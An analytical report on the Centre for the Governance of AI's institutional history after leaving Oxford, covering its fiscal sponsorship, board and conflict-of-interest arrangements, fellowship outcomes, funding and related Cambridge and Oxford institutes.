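After leaving Oxford, GovAI needed a legal body that could accept grants, sign contracts and employ people. Setting up a new charity takes time, so it used fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. Its sponsor was the charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which later renamed itself Effective Ventures. One of the charity's projects kept the old name.

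Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) covers the year to June 2022, during which GovAI joined. GovAI was a joint project of the British charity and its American sister organization, based mainly in the British one.

According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI's research and training. The money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, but GovAI planned the work and used the funds. Effective Ventures also handled many operational tasks for GovAI, which later had to hire its own staff to take them over.

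GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy described who had authority over the organization. Garfinkel, as director, made the final decisions on most matters. GovAI had committed to following the recommendations of its five-person advisory board, although they were not binding. The trustees of Effective Ventures held legal authority.

The difference would have mattered in a serious disagreement. GovAI had promised to follow the advisory board's advice, but if Garfinkel had decided to accept a donation against that advice, the advisers could only have resigned, complained publicly or appealed to the trustees. The trustees could have stopped him, and they could also have refused a donation that both he and the advisers wanted.

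In practice, the trustees seem to have left GovAI largely alone. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) delegated daily operations to its chief executive and project directors, and GovAI described itself as autonomous from the charity's other projects. The trustees also had many other responsibilities. The British and American charities' combined income had risen in a year from about £44 million to £138 million, much of it from Open Philanthropy and individual donors. Their projects included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford that the British charity bought in April 2022.

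Joining Effective Ventures freed GovAI from the faculty's rules but kept it among people who knew FHI well. Two of the six trustees at the time, Toby Ord and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, were also on GovAI's advisory board. Ord worked at FHI, and a third trustee, Owen Cotton-Barratt, had run the institute's Research Scholars Programme until that summer. A fourth, Nick Beckstead, had investigated Open Philanthropy's two large grants to FHI. Effective Ventures described itself as affiliated with FHI, and its accounts included a fund for the institute's share of the costs of Trajan House.

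This overlap made supervision easier, since these trustees understood the work, but also less detached. At least until Ord resigned as a trustee in July 2022, a third of the trustees judging any dispute between GovAI and its advisers would have been advisers themselves.

Between 2021 and 2024, GovAI was independent of Oxford but did not legally control itself. It could recruit and raise money without asking the Faculty of Philosophy. In its own policy, GovAI called the sponsorship temporary and explained what would happen once it became "fully independent". This is hard to reconcile with the claim on its website that it became an independent nonprofit in 2021.

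### Dafoe's two roles

When the team announced that it was leaving Oxford, it said Dafoe would continue to co-lead GovAI while he worked at DeepMind. A commenter on *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, with the username ofer, objected that this created a severe conflict of interest, because GovAI was supposed to study regulation of AI companies, which could reduce the value of Alphabet. The commenter quoted questions from GovAI's research agenda about when the state should intervene, what legal tools it could use to control AI companies, and how those companies were likely to regard its involvement. The commenter wanted to know how a DeepMind employee's leadership would affect that research.

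The reader at first also claimed that Alphabet has a legal duty to maximize its share price, but later withdrew this and kept the rest of the objection. The rest does not depend on such a duty, because someone who works for a company may favour its interests out of loyalty or because colleagues there have persuaded them.

The reader thought the conflict would apply to anything GovAI did or avoided doing about regulation. Avoided work is more troubling, because outsiders can point out the errors in a biased report but can't examine a project that an organization never started because it would embarrass an AI company.

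A member of the team replied that GovAI would continue to study regulation. They added that in most of its policy work so far, GovAI had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation or praised particular companies. They linked to examples, including papers on technical standards, antitrust decisions and the US government's powers over AI.

GovAI had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but the reply listed several likely safeguards. Neither industry, policy nor academia would have a majority on the board. Dafoe would share leadership with others. People with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision, for example if GovAI published a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behaved. The team also expected GovAI not to pay or closely manage most of its collaborators.

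The appeal to past work is weak. Nearly all of it dated from before Dafoe had an employer with a stake in regulation, so it could not show how he would act afterwards. A habit of not taking sides also favors companies that prefer light regulation, because researchers with that habit rarely recommend anything stricter.

Recusal, or withdrawing from decisions, is a better safeguard. It can keep a DeepMind employee from influencing a ranking that includes DeepMind. But it applies only when there is a decision to make, so it does little about projects that nobody proposes. The best way to prevent such omissions is to have other people choose the research agenda.

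Before the relaunch, Dafoe became GovAI's president, advising the organization and collaborating on research, while Garfinkel led it. GovAI then published a conflict-of-interest policy, which confirmed that Garfinkel made the final decisions except those reserved for the advisory board or the trustees. By the time GovAI published a later version, Dafoe chaired the advisory board.

Under the policy, GovAI asks team members and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision. If the conflict is strong, it also asks them not to offer opinions or anything else that could plausibly bias the outcome. The policy does not define the two levels or name anyone to judge which one applies. A ranking of AI companies would probably be a strong conflict for Dafoe. A paper on whether governments should license all advanced AI systems is harder to classify, because licensing would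 affect DeepMind and all its competitors.

Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, therefore no longer had daily control of GovAI, but he still chaired the advisory board whose advice it had promised to follow. Two other advisers, McCauley and Helen Toner, were directors of OpenAI until November 2023. They served on a nonprofit's board and did not answer to shareholders as Alphabet's managers do. Even so, for about two years three of GovAI's five advisers held posts at companies whose regulation it studied. The recusal rule covered all three, but the policy discussed only Dafoe's case.

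The dispute also concerned donations. An early version of GovAI's policy stated that it did not currently accept funding from "private companies", and the same reader asked whether this included companies listed on the stock market, such as Alphabet. The reader also wanted a lasting ban, because the possibility of future money can influence an organization. The later policy excludes donations from "for-profit organisations", which includes listed companies. It still uses the word "currently", so GovAI has not ruled out accepting them in the future.

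The reader also suggested that GovAI require every board member's approval before accepting money from outside effective altruism. This would have placed the strictest check on the smallest part of GovAI's income. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, whose own views about AI could also affect what GovAI chose to study. GovAI's general promise to refuse donations that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy does apply to every donor, but GovAI itself decides which donations to refuse on those grounds.

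Outsiders cannot always check these decisions. After GovAI published its annual report for 2021, the same reader asked about a donor that was hard to research. GovAI answered that the donor wished to remain anonymous and removed the donor's name from the report. It added that the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry, which would be reassuring, but readers could not verify it.

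### What changed in 2024

In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI announced its second departure, this time from Effective Ventures. It expected independence to make it easier to build a global presence and deepen its relationships with important partners. This separation needs less explanation than the one in 2021, since both sides had known from the start that the sponsorship was temporary. GovAI did not complain about Effective Ventures. At least one other project, the Atlas Fellowship for high school students, had already left the charity.

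GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes several steps in the change. GovAI first had to replace the services its sponsor had provided, and it more than doubled its operations team during the year.

It also set up two legal bodies. The American one is a charity exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and US donors can generally deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. The British one is a company limited by guarantee, a form often used by nonprofits. It has no shareholders, but its members promise to pay a fixed sum, usually very small, if it closes with debts. *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI*, its entry in the UK's official register at Companies House, lists its incorporation date as 7 August 2024.

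The American body wholly controls the British company, so GovAI, which had developed at Oxford and still had its main office in the city, became an American charity with a British subsidiary. GovAI says this structure ensures that both bodies serve charitable, scientific and educational purposes under US rules.

In the last step, the advisory board became a formal board of directors and took over the role that the trustees of Effective Ventures had played. The directors can now block a donation that Garfinkel wants to accept without appealing to another charity. The British company has a separate board, which consisted of Ord and two GovAI employees, Markus Anderljung and Paul Harding. Since employees hold two of its three seats, effective supervision of Garfinkel has to come from the American board.

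The membership also changed when the formal board took over. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left, and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were invited to join. The table lists the members' known ties to FHI and any posts they had held at GovAI's main funder or fiscal sponsor.

| Member | Advisory board, 2021 | Board of directors, early 2025 | Tie to FHI | Post at main funder or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
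| Ajeya Cotra | Yes | No | None known | Researcher at Open Philanthropy |
| Allan Dafoe | Yes | No | Led the governance team | None known |
| Tasha McCauley | Yes | Yes | None known | Trustee of Effective Ventures from July 2021 |
| Toby Ord | Yes | Yes | Researcher | Trustee of Effective Ventures until July 2022 |
| Helen Toner | Yes | Yes | Affiliate of GovAI, not on the staff | Earlier worked at Open Philanthropy |
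| Jeffrey Ding | No | Yes | Researcher on the governance team | None known |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | No | Yes | Administrator | None known |

GovAI thanked Dafoe and Cotra for three years of service but did not say why they left. Their outside jobs are a plausible reason. Dafoe worked for an AI company and Cotra for GovAI's largest funder, and by then no one who stayed on the board had either kind of job. Such ties matter more for a director with a binding vote than for an adviser. The result is close to what the critic of 2021 had asked for, but GovAI has published nothing that links it to that dispute.

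GovAI considered dozens of candidates for its board and chose two academics who had worked at FHI. Ding had written his report on China's AI strategy there and was now a political scientist at George Washington University. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been FHI's administrator before he became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the year after FHI closed, its former staff held three of the board's five seats, up from two in 2021, counting Ord, who still worked at the institute then.

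This may mean that GovAI trusts people it already knows. It may also mean that few people who had never worked at FHI had studied the governance of advanced AI for long enough to oversee such an organization. Both men had since built careers elsewhere, so their appointment is weak evidence of FHI's continuing influence and better evidence that the field was still small.

The board has since changed again. Ord was still a director when GovAI published its annual report in early 2026, but GovAI's *Team* page now lists only Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner as board members. Dafoe is now an affiliate, although his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative still describes him as a board member. He and three other affiliates work at Google DeepMind. The company's employees can still contribute to GovAI's research, but none has a vote on its board.

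GovAI has been legally independent since 2024. It has its own board, and it completed its first audit in 2025. It is less independent financially. In the report announcing its split from Effective Ventures, GovAI acknowledged that it had relied on a small number of donors, the largest of which was Open Philanthropy. A funder of that size can have influence without a board seat, because GovAI would have to shrink or find other donors if the funder withdrew.

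## GovAI since 2021 as a training ground

From 2023 to 2025, GovAI took on about 140 people for three-month fellowships, more than three times FHI's staff at its peak. More than half of the fellows arrived after FHI closed. GovAI treats this training as one of its two main tasks, alongside research, because it thinks governments and AI companies are short of people who understand the subject.

### How the programmes work

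The largest programme is the Seasonal Fellowship, for people who are new to AI governance or want to move into it from another career. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, choose a research question with the supervisor's advice, and then write a report, article or opinion piece for readers who might use it. They meet the supervisor every week, comment on one another's drafts, and attend seminars and Q&A sessions with experts. GovAI also encourages them to talk to its staff and contacts about their next job. Fellows in London received £12,000 for the three months.

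In 2026 GovAI added an Applied Track, because organizations in the field were also looking for managers, fundraisers and communications staff. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects such as organizing an event series and designing a course for policymakers. GovAI or a partner organization proposes the projects. Partners have included two of GovAI's funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

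Research Scholars stay for a year and have more freedom. GovAI had 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. In a report GovAI published in December 2025, one scholar, Amelia Michael, compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. She found the totals were similar, so American companies' interest in the Emirates probably has some other cause, such as subsidies or a wish to avoid delays at home. GovAI also keeps some scholars on as Research Fellows, with two-year contracts.

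GovAI lends some of its staff to public bodies on secondment. Scholars who want experience of government have worked part-time or full-time at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that compares and advises on their policies. A short-staffed department gains an expert, and the scholar learns how officials make decisions. But secondments also place employees of a privately funded group inside institutions whose policies the group hopes to inform.

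People who cannot leave their jobs can take a 12-week policy course instead. GovAI first tried it in 2023, and 16 people completed the second round in 2025. The autumn 2026 course was for professionals in the US government and at think tanks. It was free and took five hours a week, three for reading and two for live evening sessions.

Michael Bennett's career shows how a fellowship can lead to a job. According to his GovAI staff profile, *Michael Bennett*, he had worked in political philosophy for ten years and was lecturing at Nottingham Trent University before he changed careers. He researched how capitalism and democracy affect each other. In 2025 he was a research fellow at SPAR, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, and he then joined GovAI's winter 2026 cohort.

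*GovAI Winter Fellowship 2026*, a notice on a third-party listings site, gives the timetable for that cohort. Applications closed on 13 July 2025. Candidates took an automated assessment and then a paid work test in August, and had interviews in September. GovAI made its final decisions in October, and the fellowship ran from 19 January to 10 April 2026. As a fellow, Bennett studied the political consequences in the UK of AI's disruption of the labour market. GovAI has since hired him as a research manager on the team that runs the London fellowships.

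### Growth and the move to two capitals

The figures below come from GovAI's annual reports for 2024 and 2025. The number of fellows in 2023 follows from GovAI's statement that the 2024 total was 50% higher.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | not given | $6.07m | $11.9m |

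GovAI's report for 2025 counts 74 fellows that year in Garfinkel's opening note and 81 in the chapter on training. GovAI does not explain the difference, but only 81 is consistent with the 125% increase it reports over 2024.

Applications grew much faster than places. GovAI received about 28 applications per fellow in 2023 and more than 220 in 2025, although these ratios are rough because people often apply in one year for a fellowship in the next. GovAI sees the rise as a sign of growing interest in AI governance, and it noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Interest alone may not explain a 14-fold rise in a single year. Applying takes little effort, and AI tools have made written answers easier to produce, so the number of serious candidates may have grown less than the number of applications.

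The staff figures include visiting posts such as those of the Research Scholars. In 2025, GovAI's spending nearly doubled, while its research team grew from 11 to 17 people. Roughly $1.8 million of the increase in spending, or 30%, went to rent, equipment and other facilities, whose share of total spending rose from about 10% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. This included the one-off cost of fitting out a new office.

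That office is in King's Cross in central London. GovAI moved there in April 2025 from Oxford, where it had shared a building with FHI. It wanted to be closer to policymakers and other organizations, and to recruit from a larger pool of people. It has since used the building for its fellows, visiting researchers and public events.

In 2024 GovAI spent less time with American policymakers than with British and European ones, although most of the companies whose regulation it advises on are American. It then expanded to Washington, where it ran its first fellowship in October 2025. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* offered $18,000 for three months, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* raised this to $21,000. Both accepted only people with the right to work in the United States, whereas the London programme can sponsor visas. GovAI now plans two Washington cohorts a year of about 20 people each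 and presents the programme as bipartisan. For 2026 it expected to train about 100 fellows across the two cities.

### What happens to the fellows

About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows from 2025 have gone to the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks.

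The 60% figure covers earlier cohorts. When GovAI published it in early 2026, none of the 2025 fellows had been gone for a full year. Later cohorts are more than twice as large, and their members may have to compete for the same jobs. GovAI has also hired some of its own former fellows, including Bennett, which can raise its placement rate. It has not published how many of the 60% work for GovAI.

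GovAI's other evidence is a 2024 survey of alumni. The average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and would increase their impact in the field by 50%. GovAI concluded from the answers that much of the benefit came from the people fellows met. The survey report gives no response rate, and alumni who left the field had less reason to reply.

Even with a perfect response rate, respondents could only guess what would have happened without the fellowship. People who enjoyed it and then found a good job may credit it too readily. Estimates of "impact" are even weaker, because impact has no agreed unit. The estimate that the fellowship advanced careers by one year is more useful, but modest. If it is right, the typical fellow would have reached the same position a year later without GovAI.

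Selection makes the 60% equally hard to interpret. GovAI chooses fellows for strong work, relevant expertise, good judgement and a "serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". It then counts how many of them have careers in AI governance. People who meet these criteria would often have found work in the field anyway. Bennett had completed another fellowship before he came to GovAI. Calvin Duff had worked for the British Foreign Office for a decade before his winter fellowship, in which he studied how Chinese internet users discuss Western essays on advanced AI.

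Duff then took another fellowship, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Going on to a further fellowship is common. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis that Chris Clay posted on the forum LessWrong, found that over 10% of more than 600 people from nine programmes, including GovAI's, did another fellowship afterwards. Clay has acknowledged that he didn't formally define some of his statistics, but a simple count of later fellowships should be fairly reliable.

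Several programmes can therefore count the same person's career as a success. Claire Dennis was a fellow at ERA, which trains researchers in Cambridge, then a Research Scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents her time there as a turning point, and GovAI lists Microsoft among the places its scholars went in 2025. Both programmes may have helped her, but adding up their successes would count her twice.

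A fair test would compare fellows with similar people whom GovAI turned away, such as candidates who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. If 50% of those candidates had jobs in AI governance a year later, compared with 60% of the fellows who were narrowly accepted, the fellowship would seem to have added ten percentage points, not 60. GovAI could improve the test by admitting the clearly strongest candidates as usual and filling the remaining places by lottery from those it rated about equally, so that only chance separated the lottery's winners and losers.

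If the test had 50 people in each group and the true rates were 60% and 50%, chance alone could put the measured difference anywhere from about minus nine points to plus 29. Detecting a ten-point effect reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group, which is four years of fellows at the size planned for 2026, even if every fellow were chosen by lottery. Some unsuccessful candidates would also join ERA or another programme, so the test would compare GovAI with the alternatives rather than with no training.

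GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers and intends to use it to improve recruitment and career support. Unless GovAI also tracks rejected candidates, the database will make the 60% figure more precise but won't explain it. Comparing individuals also wouldn't settle whether the whole field gains. If a former fellow takes a government post that another capable applicant would have filled, the gain is only the difference between how well the two would do the job.

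### Who pays

GovAI's named donors for 2025 are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Smaller gifts came through two online platforms, one of them run by Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded. The 2024 donors also included the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous individuals.

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these. In February 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it awarded GovAI $2,995,207 for general support and $441,613 for field building, according to Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's public grant records. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists another $2,800,000 and mentions further support in May without giving the amount. The three grants with known amounts total $6,236,820, equal to 52% of GovAI's spending that year.

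That percentage compares money awarded in 2025 with money spent in 2025, but Coefficient Giving's grants often cover more than one year. Its 2021 grant covered two years, as did the $400,000 it awarded in November 2024. If the three known 2025 grants each cover two years, only about $3.1 million of that money would be for the first year, or 26% of spending, although money left from earlier grants would have covered part of the rest. The May grant would raise the share. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving does not publish all of its AI safety grants.

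Combining two years reduces the problem. Public grants for 2024 and 2025 total about $9.7 million, or 54% of the roughly $18 million GovAI spent over the same period. About half is a reasonable but rough estimate of GovAI's dependence on this funder.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $756,000 for GovAI, but $696,000 of this is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The fund uses such pledges partly to help organizations find new supporters. GovAI also wants new supporters, and in early 2025 it planned to hire a professional fundraiser so that it would rely less on a few donors.

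Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of GovAI's board, was one of the 12 people who evaluated applications in that round. His group of six recommended no money for GovAI. Most of the award, $431,000, came from a calculation that averaged the views of all 12 evaluators, which the fund has published only by group. His influence on the result was probably small, but the overlap shows that GovAI's board members and the people who advise its potential donors come from a small group.

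### Organizations founded by former fellows and scholars

GovAI says that alumni of its programmes have launched Trajectory Labs and the Safe AI Forum. The claim appears in a GovAI job advertisement, *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, which does not name the founders or the programmes they attended.

Trajectory Labs is a startup in Berkeley, California, that builds safety tests and training environments for the leading AI companies. In a training environment, an AI model practises a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. The founder is a GovAI alumnus, probably a former Research Scholar rather than a three-month fellow, because GovAI writes that a past scholar used the post to launch an organization that does exactly this work. The company sells technical services to AI developers and is not an AI governance think tank. A separate group with the same name opened an AI safety office in Toronto,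 which *Announcing Trajectory Labs* describes.

The Safe AI Forum, which organizes international dialogues on AI safety, is closer to GovAI's own subject. According to GovAI, a former trainee started the Forum, and the two organizations have kept working together since. GovAI also lists it among the think tanks that hired fellows from the 2025 cohorts, and it has offered projects to fellows on the Applied Track. Such opportunities help explain how a small training programme can influence a field.

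GovAI wants more such organizations. Its Entrepreneur-in-Residence post pays someone a year's salary to start a new project in AI governance or safety, and partner funders provide $150,000 in initial funding. GovAI will have contributed much more than a few months of training to anything founded this way. The new project will also probably start with money from donors GovAI already knows, so the effects of training and funding will be as hard to separate as they are for FHI's alumni.

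These bodies are a second generation of FHI descendants, since their founders came through GovAI after it had left the institute. Former FHI staff at GovAI, including Garfinkel and chief of staff Georg Arndt, can still pass on the institute's ideas. GovAI also still studies catastrophic risks. In 2025 its researcher Luca Righetti estimated how much AI could raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, a question that would have suited FHI.

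But much of what fellows now learn comes from outside FHI. Valerie Belu, who directs the training, previously held university posts in politics and European studies. Recent projects concern labour markets, data centres and the details of European law, none of which was central to FHI's work. A founder who trained in London in 2025 may know FHI only from its publications.

FHI's influence also weakens with each step. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that GovAI would not exist without FHI, and a 25% chance that a particular founder would not have started an organization without GovAI. The chance that the organization depends on FHI through this route is then 80% of 25%, or 20%. Even if FHI gets most of the credit for creating GovAI, it gets only a small share of the credit for what GovAI's trainees do later.

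The Safe AI Forum and Trajectory Labs are therefore better counted as descendants of GovAI and left out of any total of organizations that came from FHI. A looser rule would soon make that total meaningless, because GovAI has about 100 new fellows a year, and people with some connection to it will soon have founded or joined a large part of the field. The total would keep growing years after FHI closed.

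## University institutes: two at Cambridge and one at Oxford

FHI was helping to create other institutes long before GovAI trained its first fellow. In 2013 its administrator was splitting his time between Oxford and Cambridge to set up a centre for the study of existential risk. In 2015 Cambridge won £10 million for a second centre, on AI, with FHI as a partner. A third institute opened at Oxford shortly before the university closed FHI.

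### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The idea for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, as Hebden recounts in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). The philosopher Huw Price was on his way to a conference dinner and shared the taxi with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. At Cambridge, Price spoke to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who was well known for his interest in threats to humanity. They invited Tallinn to give a public lecture, and when the three met they agreed to found a centre.

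Price dates CSER to June 2012, when its website appeared, and the public launch followed in November. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, a 2024 job notice, gives 2015 as the date instead. Both dates make sense, because the founders announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, and its first three postdoctoral researchers were due to start in summer 2015.

FHI became involved after the launch. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post evidently written by FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price contacted the institute about applying for grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a project led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta. The grant would have let CSER hire a full research team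 in the spring of 2014. The application passed two rounds but seems to have failed in the last, since the grant is missing from Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2015.

Tallinn made the first donation, which paid for lectures, workshops and fundraising. It also paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so FHI could hire part-time staff to take over some of his work. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER.

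Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist by training, came to Oxford in 2011 to manage a research programme on the impacts of future technology, and in practice he was also FHI's deputy director. By his own account, he increased its full-time staff from five to 16. He became CSER's executive director in October 2014 but kept his FHI post until April 2015. According to Sandberg, he worked on the bus between the two cities.

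His CV lists four grants worth £3.9 million. One was £1 million for a centre on AI policy that Cambridge shared with Oxford. It started in 2016, a year before Dafoe's programme, so some of FHI's early work on AI policy was done jointly with Cambridge.

Sandberg describes FHI and CSER as siblings that shared a focus on existential risk but developed separately. This is more accurate than calling CSER an offshoot of FHI, because CSER's founders, first donor and host all came from outside FHI, and Price approached FHI only after CSER's public launch.

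CSER has a staff link to FHI, although an unusually strong one. FHI regarded CSER's establishment as a matter of the highest priority, and the man who did most of the building was on FHI's staff for almost all of that time. Building an institute is much harder than announcing one, so one could argue for a closer relationship and call him a founder in all but name. But he writes in his CV that he established CSER "in collaboration with its Founders", so he doesn't count himself among them.

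Cambridge and the governance team have also shared people and training. In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh co-supervised an undergraduate paper by Markus Anderljung, who later joined GovAI. Matthijs Maas has worked both on Dafoe's team and at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which has listed Dafoe as an affiliate. This overlap in people is therefore poor evidence of which institute influenced the other.

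CSER is only partly an AI organization. Under Rees's influence, it quickly took up synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering. It opened a monthly seminar series in March 2015 with a debate on experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that one laboratory doing such research for one year was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. The chance of an accident is small, but a pandemic could kill more than a billion people, and even a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing a billion comes to 2,000 deaths on average. FHI used the same kind of reasoning about extinction. Derek Smith, a co-author of one of the studies, replied that the research was essential for learning which mutations matter and how well existing vaccines would work.

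By June 2022, CSER had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Most of that fund's money comes from Tallinn, CSER's first donor, so he was probably still supporting the centre ten years on. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant and adds that the institute's support allowed CSER to offer its next director a five-year post. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took the job in July 2023 but left for a senior post at Columbia after about a year and a half.

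CSER then advertised a director's post lasting only one year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) said the post might become permanent if the centre's new master's degree in global risk and resilience succeeded. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist whose research includes nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. CSER was still hiring in 2026, including for a post on a programme with funding from UKRI, the British government's main research funder, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

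Ó hÉigeartaigh led CSER's major research projects until 2020. He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI that CSER runs with the second Cambridge centre. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, says he also works with research leaders in China and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference.

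### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The second centre had far more money from the start. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, gave Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, the university had developed the proposal with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Price became director, and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani became his deputy. CRASSH supported this centre too, and researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, joined as partners.

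Oxford presented the award partly as a success for FHI. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom said the money would let FHI "significantly further scale up our own research". Sandberg also mentions the centre among the projects that followed as FHI's work on AI risk expanded. Neither source gives FHI's share of the £10 million, and Sandberg's breakdown of the institute's income up to 2016 includes nothing from Leverhulme. FHI may have received little of the money, or received it later.

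The centre's staff link to FHI is weaker than CSER's. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI eight months before the award and by then worked for Cambridge. FHI itself was a research partner at another university.

The £10 million was more than twice the £4.2 million in Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income for 2005 to 2016, and it came more than a year before Open Philanthropy's first big grant to FHI. A conventional academic funder was therefore willing to pay for research on the long-term future of AI while effective altruist money was still a minor part of FHI's income, so organizations with ties to FHI could exist without effective altruist funding.

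The Leverhulme Centre also resembles FHI less than GovAI does. Ó hÉigeartaigh said at the time that it would place CSER's concerns about highly capable AI in a broader context that included different kinds of intelligence and autonomous weapons. The centre's research now ranges from algorithmic transparency to AI's effects on democracy. Its executive director, Rachel Adams, also runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable uses of AI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

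One would expect this difference if an institute's funder shapes its research at least as much as its origins do. But the centre also had a weaker tie to FHI than GovAI did, and its leaders came from elsewhere in academia. Any of these could explain its broader agenda, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

At Oxford, FHI lost most of its research on AI governance when Dafoe's team left in 2021, but it kept some influence on policy, much of it through Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) explained existential risk to general readers, and the British prime minister quoted it in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office on risks to future generations. As first author, he wrote *Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, with people from GovAI,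 CSER and other organizations. But AI was only one of his subjects, and the hiring freeze made it hard for FHI to build another governance team.

AI governance research at Oxford now continues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which is in the Social Sciences Division, whereas FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, in the Humanities Division. Its leaders are Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations and the regulation of advanced AI, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher.

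The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative probably began in 2023 or very early in 2024. Trager was speaking in Oxford as a member of the university by October 2023, according to its events listing, OxTalks. By February 2024 the Initiative was publishing news of its own work, and that month Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, spoke at one of its events about AI in criminal justice. On 26 April, ten days after FHI closed, the Initiative held a public event on how providers of computing power could help regulate AI. The two bodies therefore overlapped, and nothing suggests that Oxford planned the Initiative as FHI's successor.

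Its leaders nevertheless had connections to FHI. Trager had been a visiting researcher with Dafoe's team. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Robert Trager* also lists him as GovAI's International Governance Lead and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Osborne's connection is older. In the programme on future technology that Ó hÉigeartaigh managed, he and Carl Frey produced the widely cited estimate that automation may threaten 47% of jobs. Sandberg counts Osborne among the FHI staff who gave evidence to Parliament.

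The Initiative's two leaders, Trager and Osborne, probably also founded it, which would give it a founder link to FHI. The link is weaker than the label suggests, because Trager was a visitor at FHI and Osborne's research career did not depend on it. Still, Trager joined the governance team's work before the team left FHI, so the Initiative is a more direct descendant than the organizations that GovAI's later trainees founded.

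Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025) records an Open Philanthropy grant to the Initiative of £4,251,555 over four years, awarded in March 2025 to create a programme in technical AI governance. This is technical research that helps people govern AI, such as work on how an inspector could check how much computing power a company had used to train a model. The grant supports graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. The Initiative had already been running for at least a year, so it must have had earlier income, but its first funder is not known.

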